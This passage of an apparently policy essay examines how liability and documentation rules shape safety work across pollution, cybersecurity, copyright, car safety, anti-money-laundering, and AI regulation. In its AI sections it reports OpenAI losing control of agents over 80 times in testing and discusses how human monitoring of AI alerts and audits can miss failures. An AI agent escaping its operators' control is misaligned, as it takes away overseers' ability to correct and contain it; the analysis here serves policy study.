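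What staff do with a control seems to matter more consistently. Factory engineers had to study their own processes to write a plan, and managers learned what to do about harassment, but hospital employees closed the phishing lesson within seconds. The two checklist studies are consistent with this explanation, although neither proves it.

The fetal monitor is an exception because nurses and doctors watch the tracing constantly and act on it, often by operating. But acting on it can't help much, because an abnormal tracing is a poor predictor of danger to the baby.

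Visible outcomes also help, because managers and researchers can use workers' compensation claims or pounds of solvent to judge whether a precaution is working. Harassment victims often stay silent, so an employer can keep a grievance procedure for decades without noticing that it does not work. But visibility alone is not enough. Every phishing-training platform counts clicks, and employers still buy the lessons, perhaps because few keep an untrained control group that would show how little the lessons add.

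These patterns come from only a few fields, and the studies otherwise have little in common. Even among the controls counted as failures, phishing lessons prevented some clicks and fetal monitors prevented some seizures. Frakes and Gruber's study of soldiers suggests that about 5 percent of treatment is waste caused by lawsuits, which is a lot of money but a small share of treatment.

### How far the results apply to AI

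The pollution laws are the closest match for California's SB 53, which also requires companies to set their own goals and write down how they will meet them. Bennear's result is therefore a reason to expect more from AI safety frameworks than their loose wording suggests. A developer that has to describe how it tests for dangerous abilities may discover that it doesn't test for them.

But factories release chemicals every year, while the catastrophes that SB 53 addresses would probably be much rarer. If ten developers each had a 2 percent chance of causing one in any year, and good frameworks cut this to 1 percent, the chance of seeing no catastrophe over five years would be 36 percent without the frameworks and 61 percent with them. Regulators would learn very little from five years without a catastrophe about whether the frameworks worked, even if they had halved each developer's annual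 risk.

Developers can count smaller failures. OpenAI, for example, admitted that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. But such counts can mislead, as the California injury logs can. A developer that starts looking harder will record more escapes, and a regulator who takes the increase as a sign of growing danger will be wrong. Levine and colleagues could use insurance claims instead of the logs, but nobody outside an AI laboratory keeps a record of what its agents do.

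Hiring software would suit a study like theirs better, because it makes thousands of decisions a year and an inspector could test it on the same applications before and after a visit. The evidence from factories does not suggest that publishing an audit would have the same effect as a visit.

Human oversight of AI is most like fetal monitoring. A person who watches a stream of alerts may act on many false ones or learn to ignore them all, and better software for reading the alerts may not help. De Vries and colleagues report that in a trial with 47,062 women, computer interpretation of fetal tracings did not improve outcomes for mothers or babies. If an AI system's logs do not contain the early signs of a failure, a company can still miss the failure even if it stores every log and assigns staff to read them.

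## When does fear of creating evidence stop useful safety work?

Some safety work produces evidence against the organisation that does it. If a test reveals a danger and an accident happens before the organisation removes it, the test report proves that the organisation knew about it. An organisation worried about lawsuits may then prefer not to run the test.

Suppose an operator has a 10 percent risk of an accident each year, an accident does $1,000 of harm, and courts find the operator negligent after 60 percent of accidents. A safety test would cost $5 and lead to repairs that cut the risk to 7 percent. But the test report would also list problems the operator had not fixed, and courts that saw it would find negligence after 90 percent of accidents.

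| | Accident risk | Chance of a negligence finding | Operator's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 10% | 60% | $60 | $100 |
| Test, and victims can use the report | 7% | 90% | $68 | $75 |
| Test, and victims cannot use the report | 7% | 60% | $47 | $75 |

The operator skips the test, although testing would save society $25. The operator would run it if the law kept the report out of court, or if courts penalized operators for not testing. For example, if failing to test raised the chance of a negligence finding to 70 percent, doing nothing would cost the operator $70, slightly more than testing. Fear of evidence therefore does the most damage where an operator faces less liability if it doesn't know about a danger than if it does.

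### Why companies call a lawyer after a cyberattack

A company that discovers hackers in its computers usually hires a specialist firm to find out how they got in. Customers whose data the hackers took may sue, and they can normally demand the company's relevant documents unless legal privilege or a similar protection covers them. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain or give legal advice, including those with experts whom a lawyer hires to help. Work-product immunity covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit. Neither protection covers the underlying facts, so a company cannot hide that it lacked a safeguard by telling a lawyer about it.

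Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) explain in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* that both protections give the company a reason to put a lawyer in charge of the investigation. The lawyer hires the investigators, directs their work and receives their findings. Insurers encourage this arrangement, and the emergency number on many cyber insurance policies goes to a law firm.

Hiring investigators through a law firm does not always keep their report from people who sue the company. In 2019 Capital One discovered that a hacker had taken the data of 100 million customers. The bank hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the next day, and together they hired the security company Mandiant to investigate under Debevoise's direction. Mandiant's report explained how the attack happened, which defences had failed and what the bank should change. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank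 to give the report to customers who were suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been different without the threat of a lawsuit. Mandiant had been on contract to the bank before the attack, and dozens of technical employees had received the report.

Clark Hill and Rutter's both failed to keep investigation reports secret in court in 2021. Clark Hill had shared its report with its IT staff and the FBI, and the court concluded from the report's recommendations that the company had wanted security expertise rather than legal advice. Rutter's lost partly because the investigators had worked alongside its IT staff. But a court protected a report prepared for Marriott that same year even though it contained recommendations, and Target kept a report secret in 2015 after running a separate investigation for business purposes.

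The rulings are hard to predict, but they tend to penalise companies for steps that make a report useful. These include hiring investigators who already know the network and can work faster, and sharing the recommendations with the IT staff who need them to improve the company's defences.

### What lawyers and investigators said

Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, investigators, insurers and others. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One lawyer estimated that about 75 percent of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling and at most 25 percent did afterward. An investigator said that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

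Lawyers were especially worried about recommendations. If investigators suggest nine improvements, the company makes three, and a later attack exploits a weakness that one of the other six would have fixed, the list becomes evidence of negligence. Several lawyers therefore wanted no recommendations in writing.

Investigators described several problems. A firm new to the company must learn its network while the attacker may still be inside it. Some lawyers require a copy of every email, and evidence can disappear while an investigator waits for a lawyer to pass on a question. IT managers lose a document they could have used to ask for money. Insurers, who could compare many attacks to learn which defences work, often receive nothing in writing.

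Several lawyers were least likely to request a report when the company's security was very poor. The companies with the most to learn may therefore have the fewest records, and anyone who studied the reports that exist would overestimate corporate security.

The interviews are good evidence that lawyers discourage written reports, though Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot establish how common the practice is. The interviews are weaker evidence that the practice leads to more attacks. Many lawyers thought spoken advice was enough, and some dismissed written recommendations as boilerplate designed to sell more services. The investigators earn money from such services. A better test would compare later attacks on companies that did and did not receive a written report.

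Most interviewees thought that companies still ran security tests before an attack, even though privilege rarely covers these tests, because the benefits outweighed the legal risk. One lawyer considered it very unlikely that an attacker would exploit the particular weakness that a test had found. A report written after an attack, by contrast, describes the failure that customers may sue over.

Some lawyers softened the earlier tests by removing dramatic language or unrealistic deadlines, and one told the testers to leave an alarming report as a draft. The company had still run the test, but a manager who saw only the milder version might have been slower to act.

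### Services that would rather not know

Copyright law can also make knowledge a legal risk. A site that stores users' videos can lose its safe harbour if it knows that a video infringes copyright, or knows facts that make the infringement obvious, and doesn't remove it promptly. The law doesn't require the site to look for infringement. If a site's staff watch 1,000 videos, 50 of which infringe, and remove only 45 of the 50, the site may have to defend its decision to leave up the other five. A competitor with the same videos whose staff watched none of them would leave up all 50, but could say that it didn't know about any of the infringement.

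The video site Vimeo faced this problem when record companies sued it. Among videos with recordings made since 1972, the trial court ruled for Vimeo on those its employees had not watched, but left open whether it should lose protection for several they had watched.

Appeal court rulings have made it safer for online services to check what their users upload. In *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.*, 676 F.3d 19 (2012), the court held that a service loses protection only if it knows about specific infringing items, or about facts that point to them. A general awareness that users upload pirated material is not enough. In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC* (2016), the same court held that a service does not lose protection merely because an employee has watched a video containing nearly all of a recognisable song, since the uploader might have had permission.

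The doctrine of wilful blindness limits how far a service can protect itself by staying ignorant. According to JD Supra, the YouTube ruling required the trial court to consider whether YouTube had deliberately avoided learning about infringing material. But the limit is narrow, because a service with no duty to look for such material is not wilfully blind merely for not looking. Vimeo employees had sometimes encouraged users to post infringing music. *Vimeo's Second Circuit DMCA Safe Harbor Win Over Capitol Records* (2016), on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the judges' view that "a handful of sporadic instances" among millions of videos could not justify removing Vimeo's safe harbor protection.

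It is unknown how many services avoid looking for this reason. The knowledge rules have not stopped YouTube, the largest video service, from checking uploads with its Content ID system. A small site without such software has more reason to worry about what its staff see. The Supreme Court's 2026 decision for Cox probably reduces that worry, though the site may still need its safe harbour against other copyright claims.

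### Punishing the company that did the sums

After a Ford Pinto caught fire in a collision, a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, later reduced to $3.5 million. The case brought notoriety to a Ford analysis that valued each life at $200,000 and rejected an $11 safety change. Viscusi (2015), in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, notes that the analysis concerned fires in rollovers, not rear-end collisions like the one in the case. It also valued a life by what courts typically awarded a victim's estate, which is far less than people will pay to reduce their own risk of death.

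Viscusi ran two experiments to test whether a better analysis would have helped. The first had 489 participants and the second had 206, all eligible for jury service. Each participant read one version of a story about a car company that could have prevented ten deaths by changing an electrical system, for $400 per car or $40 million in total, but did not. A court had already awarded $800,000 in compensation, and participants decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

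| What the company had done | Participants who favoured punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis that valued a life at $3 million, the government's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how similar ones had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

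Participants made the company pay more when it had placed a higher value on a life. Viscusi suggests that they treated the company's figure as an anchor, a starting number they had to exceed to send a message. The abstract of the original study, *Corporate Risk Analysis* (Viscusi 2000), states that risk analysis also made punitive damages more frequent, whereas the 2015 summary reports higher amounts but no clear change in frequency.

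Viscusi considers the company's decision reasonable because the change would have cost $4 million per life saved, and the government valued a life at $3 million. But he also puts economists' estimates from that period at about $7 million. At that value, preventing ten deaths was worth $70 million, so the company should have spent the $40 million. Participants who thought it had done too little may have been right, but that is no reason to punish a company more for having considered whether the change was worth its cost.

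Real trials also differ from the experiments, in which participants answered a survey instead of hearing both sides' witnesses and debating a verdict. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the result unsurprising after the controversy over the Pinto. Judges may react less strongly, since Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found state judges less prone than mock jurors to mistaken beliefs about risk. Avoiding analysis also gave the company little protection, because 85 percent of participants still wanted to punish it.

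General Motors (GM) may show what happens when a company learns that its written safety analysis can be used against it in court. In 1999 a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against GM, after victims' lawyers used an engineer's memo that put the cost of deaths in fuel fires at about $2 per car. By 2014, when GM recalled cars whose ignition switches could cut the engine and disable the airbags, an internal memo had told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "safety" and "you're toast". GM officials had classified the switch problem as a matter of convenience.

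GM attributed 13 deaths to the faulty switch. At the Transportation Department's value of $9.1 million per life, preventing them would have been worth $118 million, more than the $100 million GM estimated in 2007 for a recall. A proper analysis might therefore have favoured fixing the cars years earlier. Viscusi suspects that past verdicts discouraged GM from doing that analysis, but admits nobody knows whether they did. Ignorance was also only part of the problem, because GM knew about the fault and had estimated the cost of a recall.

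### Do AI developers face the same incentive?

AI developers have reason to worry that their records will be used against them. If OpenAI had never counted how often it lost control of agents, it would have had no figure to admit, and California could not have cited one in its lawsuit.

Meta, which also develops AI, has faced a similar accusation over its social media research. In a court filing that became public in November 2025, American school districts alleged that Meta ended a 2020 study after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed and anxious. Meta replied that the study's method was flawed. The dispute shows how research can become evidence, but it does not show that Meta stopped the study for legal reasons.

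Developers also have strong reasons to test. They can't improve a model without measuring what it does, and customers want to see results. SB 53's publication duties and the disclosure rule in Europe's new liability directive also make it riskier to skip or hide the tests they cover. These rules do less to encourage work that nobody requires, such as an extra test for an unlikely danger or a frank written account of an incident.

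If AI developers behave like the companies that Schwarcz and colleagues studied, they will keep testing models before release but write less after something goes wrong. Staff may also raise concerns in meetings instead of by email. SB 53 protects some employees from retaliation for reporting catastrophic risks, but it does not stop an injured person's lawyers from using an employee's warning against the company.

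There is no good evidence yet that fear of creating evidence is stopping useful safety work at AI developers. Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed people in cybersecurity, but nobody appears to have done the same with AI developers' lawyers and safety staff, and outsiders can find little trace of a test that a company decided not to run. Researchers with access to a developer could check whether its incident reports became shorter or less frequent after California sued OpenAI in November 2026.

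### Protecting the record

US law protects some safety work from being used as evidence in court. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a visitor injured by a forklift cannot use the company's later decision to fit better brakes to prove that it was negligent. Without this rule, the company might leave the old brakes in place until the trial was over. But the rule protects the repair more clearly than the investigation that led to it, and the investigation report may recommend ten repairs when the company makes only four.

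Aviation has protections for people who report mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential accounts of errors and near misses from American pilots, air traffic controllers and others. It removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The aviation regulator generally cannot use a report to punish its sender, and a pilot who reports promptly can often avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes. Crash investigators can examine flight recorders and wreckage, so keeping reports confidential does not leave them dependent on the airline's account.

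Some American states have created self-audit privileges, which let a company keep its voluntary environmental audits out of court. The federal Environmental Protection Agency has opposed these privileges. It prefers to reduce penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations.

The main objection to such privileges is that they can hide wrongdoing. A factory might put its most damaging information into an audit so that its neighbours could never use it. A broad enough privilege could also have covered the emails that led to Cox losing its safe harbour.

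Schwarcz and colleagues try to meet this objection by separating the analysis from the evidence. They would let a company keep its response to a cyberattack out of court, even after sharing it with insurers and regulators, but require it to disclose specific evidence about the attack. One version would also require the company to preserve server logs and copies of disks for the victims' own experts. Viscusi proposes a narrower protection for risk analyses that follow the government's methods. The company could use such an analysis in its defence, but the victim could not introduce it separately. The company would lose this protection if the analysis favoured a safety change and it refused to make the change.

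Keeping a test report secret helps victims if it persuades the operator to run a test it would otherwise have skipped, but hurts them if the operator would have tested anyway. In the example at the start, victims bear $40 of uncompensated expected harm if the operator doesn't test, $28 if it tests and the report is secret, and $7 if it tests and they can use the report. Schwarcz and colleagues found little sign that fear of lawsuits was stopping companies from testing their security before an attack, so they would leave those tests unprotected.

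## Which changes to the rules would tie the record to the result?

A law that keeps safety reports out of court changes one of an operator's incentives. Lawmakers and regulators can also change how much an operator benefits from good documentation, the consequences of a false alarm, who checks the operator's work, and who pays when somebody gets hurt.

### Asking banks for less paperwork

On October 9, FinCEN (2025) and four banking regulators told US banks that they do not have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). If a bank chooses to document it anyway, a short statement is usually enough. FinCEN's (2025) announcement of the guidance quoted John Hurley, a Treasury official who wanted reports to help investigators instead of "overwhelming the system with noise".

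Five days later, the law firm K&L Gates still recommended writing the note to show any examiner that the bank had considered the facts carefully (ReVeal, 2025, *New FinCEN FAQs Clarify Certain SAR Filing Requirements*). The advice makes sense because banks never wrote these notes to meet a legal duty. FinCEN encouraged them in 2006 but did not require them.

Suppose a note costs a bank $25 in staff time, and 1 in 10,000 of the customers it decides not to report is later caught laundering money. The note is worth writing if it would reduce the bank's penalty in that case by more than $250,000. AmSouth paid $50 million, so a cautious bank may well think the note is worth writing. The guidance doesn't change this calculation, because it doesn't change the penalty for a missed report.

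In October 2000, FinCEN suggested that banks report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days. Over time, people came to read this suggestion as a duty to review the customer separately after each report. The 2025 guidance explains that no such duty exists.

The guidance may do more for customers whose cash transactions come close to the $10,000 limit for automatic reports. A bank does not have to report a customer for that alone, but only if it has reason to suspect that the customer is trying to avoid the limit. However, "reason to suspect" is the same vague standard as before, and a bank looking at four deposits of $9,500 may still decide that filing is safer.

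The main objection to dropping the notes is that some are useful. The analyst who asked a customer about his builder could record the answer for the next analyst who sees a large withdrawal. Without notes, an examiner cannot easily tell a bank that checked its customers from one that did not. Regulators took a more promising step in September 2026, when they reminded banks that they may ask customers about the purpose of a transaction or the source of their money, provided they do not reveal a SAR. Asking can settle a suspicion that a defensive report would only pass on. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) interprets the reminder as a sign that regulators want banks to talk to their customers more.

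### Punishing only serious failures

Banks would have less reason to file defensively if an isolated mistake could not lead to a large penalty. In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a rule that separates establishing an anti-money-laundering programme from maintaining it. A bank establishes a programme by adopting suitable policies and controls, arranging independent tests, training its staff and appointing a responsible officer in the United States. It maintains the programme by carrying it out "in all material respects".

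Regulators could still take action against any bank that had not established a proper programme. They could take major action against a bank that had established one only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. They would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice of major supervisory action and consider its views. An analyst's mistake in clearing one launderer would probably count as an isolated failure. TD Bank left 92 percent of its transaction volume outside its automated monitoring, which surely would not count as isolated.

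This distinction could solve a problem in Takáts's model, where a single fine has to make the bank monitor transfers without making it report innocent ones. If examiners can check directly that the bank monitors transfers, the fine for a missed report only has to make the bank report the suspicious ones. In the earlier example, the lowest fine that works would fall from about 58 to about 12, and the bank still wouldn't report everything unless the fine exceeded 137.

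But regulators could weaken the penalty too much. If they excused half of all missed reports, a fine of 200 would act like a fine of 100, which works. If they excused three-quarters, it would act like a fine of 50, too low to make the bank monitor unless examiners enforce monitoring separately.

Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, accepts that banks should not face major penalties for minor documentation errors, but fears that regulators will struggle to act against a bank whose programme is "polished" on paper but fails in practice. A bank can reduce its alerts by improving its software, but also by making the software less sensitive or ignoring risky customers. The group therefore asks FinCEN to state that a fall in reports does not by itself prove that a programme has become more effective. It also wants a failure in one high-risk business, such as private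 banking, to count as significant even if the rest of the bank works well.

*Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security institute, points out that a sophisticated launderer needs only one gap at one bank. It gives the example of an alleged Chinese network that moved $92 million through fake companies at North Carolina branches of three large banks. This did not require a general breakdown at any of the banks.

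The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) has nearly the opposite worry, that replacing clear benchmarks with a judgement about whether a programme is "effective" may give regulators more discretion. Both objections could prove right, because a vague threshold can discourage a cautious regulator from acting and still leave banks afraid of an aggressive one.

The best evidence that weaker enforcement could mean fewer useful reports for the authorities comes from Italy, where banks filed more reports after disciplinary action and the extra reports were about as good as the earlier ones. If American banks respond in the same way, regulators who stop disciplining smaller failures will lose some good reports, but if those banks already report far too much, most of the lost reports will be poor ones. No American study has settled which is closer to the truth.

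FinCEN's proposal would treat a programme as effective if the bank has established and maintained it as the rule requires, regardless of how many launderers it catches, even though FinCEN presents the proposal as a move from technical compliance to effectiveness. FinCEN has a fair reason for this, since no bank can detect every illicit transaction. It also rejects "paper programs". For example, a bank would fail if it found in its own testing that a new type of customer was risky but kept treating those customers as low-risk. Forcing banks to act on what they learn would be an improvement, but it would not measure whether the programme works.

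FDD's suggestion comes closer to measuring results. Before each inspection, examiners would receive figures on how often law enforcement used the bank's reports, along with indicators of defensive filing. The figures would need careful reading, because investigators also use reports just to find an address. But examiners could at least compare similar banks on something other than the number of reports.

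None of these changes is in force. The Federal Reserve (2026) published a matching proposal on July 7, but left out the duty to consult FinCEN. The board gave no reason for the omission and approved the proposal by six votes to one (Davis Polk, 2026). The dissenting governor, Barr (2026), objected in *Statement on the Proposal for Bank Anti-money Laundering Programs* to a "new, undefined standard" that might make it harder to show whether banks were complying. The Federal Reserve has asked whether the term needs clarifying, and its comment period ended on September 7 (WilmerHale, *Federal Reserve Follows (To a Degree) FinCEN and Other Banking Agencies*, 2026). In late October, *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) still described FinCEN's overhaul as a proposal. FinCEN plans to give banks 12 months to adapt after it issues a final rule, so the new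 threshold is unlikely to apply before the end of 2027.

Banks would still have reasons to worry. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit would not affect criminal prosecutions. States also have their own regulators, and in July 2026 New York's announced a $50 million penalty against Swedbank for withholding information from an investigation. The limit also covers only banks, so it would not have helped the broker UBS Financial Services, which FinCEN fined $125 million in August for wilful violations.

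### Making false alarms cost something

Takáts's proposed fee on every report would discourage banks from filing weak ones, but it exists only in a theoretical model. Politicians would find it hard to defend charging banks for reporting possible terrorists, especially if a bank then failed to report a real one.

A reward for reports that lead to a conviction might be easier to explain. In the example of Takáts's model, laundering is about eleven times as common among transfers that look suspicious as among the rest, so the bank would expect to gain far more from reporting the suspicious ones. But cases can take years, and investigators may have trouble deciding which of several reports deserves the credit.

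Copyright law already penalizes false notices, but not when the sender honestly believes the mistaken notice. Congress could extend the penalty to careless mistakes. Suppose that 5.7 percent of a company's notices are plainly mistaken, the lowest estimate from Urban and colleagues' main sample, and that the company owes $100 whenever a user successfully disputes one. The company would expect to pay about 3 cents per notice if 1 in 200 of the affected users did so, a negligible amount, but $2.85 if half of them did, enough to pay somebody to check the doubtful cases.

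The same charge might deter a composer who has no lawyer and finds hundreds of copies of her music online. Lawmakers could exempt people who send few notices, or charge large senders only when their error rate passes a limit. A charge would be a bad idea for requests to remove intimate images, because it might make victims too afraid to ask.

### Auditors the company does not choose

An independent auditor can discover that a safety programme is bad even though its records are good. How likely this is depends on what the auditor is allowed to see, and Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels". The first matches the best current practice, and they recommend it as a baseline for frontier AI. At the second, their near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. The third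 and fourth are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them in some important way.

A determined developer could therefore mislead its auditor even in a second-level audit. The audit would still be worth doing, because most of the failures described so far involved neglect or wishful thinking, which are easier to find than an elaborate deception. But a court should know the level of an audit before treating a clean result as strong proof of care.

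Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, for instance after a major change to a model. An old certificate would then have less evidentiary value, because a company could not keep relying on a favourable report about a system it had since replaced.

The harder problem is who hires the auditor, because an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. The companies that signed up to the White House commitments are hiring their own auditors, and frontier developers will probably do the same when Illinois's annual audits begin in 2028, unless the state arranges something else.

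Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire auditors to measure their pollution. In an experiment, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund, and had independent staff recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it cannot show the separate effect of how the auditors were chosen. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than the quality of an AI developer's safety decisions.

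Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and the AI industry. They call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" with the power to withdraw accreditation, modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of public companies.

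The main objection to having a regulator assign auditors is practical. The AI auditing field has to grow quickly without lowering its standards, and many of the people who understand frontier models well enough to audit them have probably worked for the developers. If the pool is very small, assigning auditors might not make them much more independent.

### Paying for the harm itself

Under strict liability, the operator in the earlier example buys control A, which halves the risk of an accident, and ignores control B, the persuasive file. Strict liability also removes much of the fear of creating evidence. The operator that skipped a $5 safety test because victims could use the report would expect to pay $100 without the test and $75 with it, so it would run the test even if every victim could read the results. The threat of punitive damages might bring back some of the fear.

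This works only if the operator expects to pay for a large enough share of the harm. Control A costs $12 and prevents $50 of expected harm, so the operator stops buying it if it expects to pay for less than 24 percent of that harm. That would happen if the operator had less than $240 to pay for a $1,000 accident, or if victims could trace fewer than 24 percent of accidents to it.

Smaller gaps can have the same effect when they occur together. Suppose the operator has $600, victims can trace 60 percent of accidents to it, and it pays them ten years later, discounting future costs by 5 percent a year. A would still be worth buying if only one of these gaps existed. Together, they reduce what A saves the operator from $50 to about $11, so the operator doesn't buy it.

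AI developers could face all of these gaps. A catastrophe might cost more than a developer owns, and investigators might never learn which company's model helped an attacker. And because accidents are rare, the managers who save money on safety may have left long before anything goes wrong.

Compulsory insurance would help with the first gap, since the insurer could pay when the firm could not. The operator would also pay for its risk every year through the premium, instead of only after a disaster. An insurer that covered the whole loss and could observe A would charge $50 less to an operator that used it. But A leaves no record, so unless the insurer inspects the operator, the operator would again benefit from having the file.

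After cyberattacks, the lawyers whom insurers wanted in charge often discouraged the written reports that insurers could have learned from. Insurers have even less information about rare AI accidents. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests concerning exclusions for AI risks, and would require frontier companies that sell to governments to have explicit cover. No premium can solve the problem for a catastrophe too large for the whole insurance industry to cover, a possibility that Anthropic's prospectus raised.

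For such risks, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes, so that developers would pay for the danger while they were still solvent. But a court would have to estimate how likely the catastrophe had been, and the best evidence might be the developer's own risk analysis, which would give developers a new reason not to write one.

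### Protection that a company has to earn

Lawmakers who want to keep a safe harbour could make it depend on performance instead of documents. A regulator might test a hiring vendor with matched applications from men and women, or a video site with complaints about both lawful and infringing clips. Only companies that handled enough of these tests correctly would receive protection.

Suppose an operator that passes such a test owes nothing for accidents, while one that fails goes to court as before, where a good file still helps its case. If an operator with control A passes 90 percent of the time, buying A alone is the cheapest choice as long as the test fails more than 30 percent of operators without A. In this example, a fairly crude test is enough to make safety worth more to the operator than the file.

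However, the protection leaves victims of an operator that passed with nothing, and it gives the operator little reason to improve further. For example, if it spent another $5 to cut its accident risk from 5 to 4 percent, society would avoid $10 of expected harm, but the operator would save only 80 cents in damages.

Legislators have proposed shielding AI developers from liability under rather different conditions. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in Congress in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over errors in AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use for their clients. In return, they would have to publish documents about the model's design, performance and limits. An early version of California's SB 813, also from 2025, would have given developers a defence in injury cases if a private body had certified their models.

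Supporters of liability shields argue that unpredictable lawsuits discourage useful products, and that developers offered protection will disclose more or accept checks they could otherwise refuse. A professional who can read about a tool's weaknesses is also well placed to catch its mistakes. Opponents answer that a shield moves the cost of harm to professionals and victims, who have less control over how the model works. Private certifiers might also compete for clients by being lenient.

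The RISE Act's condition is the weaker of the two, because a developer could describe a dangerous model accurately and keep its protection. Certification could be better, but only if the certifier tests the model and does not depend on the developer's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues also recommend safe harbours, but for people who audit or research AI systems in good faith. They want these safe harbours to avoid a "liability gap".

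Performance tests for frontier AI would also face the difficulties that led legislators to avoid fixed standards. The regulator would at least have to keep the questions secret and change them often. Until tests improve, a narrower liability shield seems wiser. A developer that passed could be protected from punitive damages but still have to compensate its victims. This would reward it for taking the test and still give it a reason to prevent further accidents.

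| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Tell banks they need not document decisions not to report | Justifying silence costs more than filing | Banks keep writing notes while missed reports remain dangerous |
| Reserve major penalties for significant or systemic failures | Fear of one mistake leads to defensive filing | A vague threshold may protect banks that neglect monitoring |
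| Charge for reports and for false notices | False alarms cost the sender almost nothing | Some useful reports and honest complaints disappear too |
| Have independent auditors test the programme | Companies set and mark their own tests | The company often chooses and pays the auditor |
| Impose strict liability and compulsory insurance | A good file reduces damages, and a frank test report increases them | Harm may be untraceable, long delayed or too large to pay for |
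| Grant safe harbours only for tested performance | Documents alone can earn protection | Companies may train for the test and stop at the pass mark |
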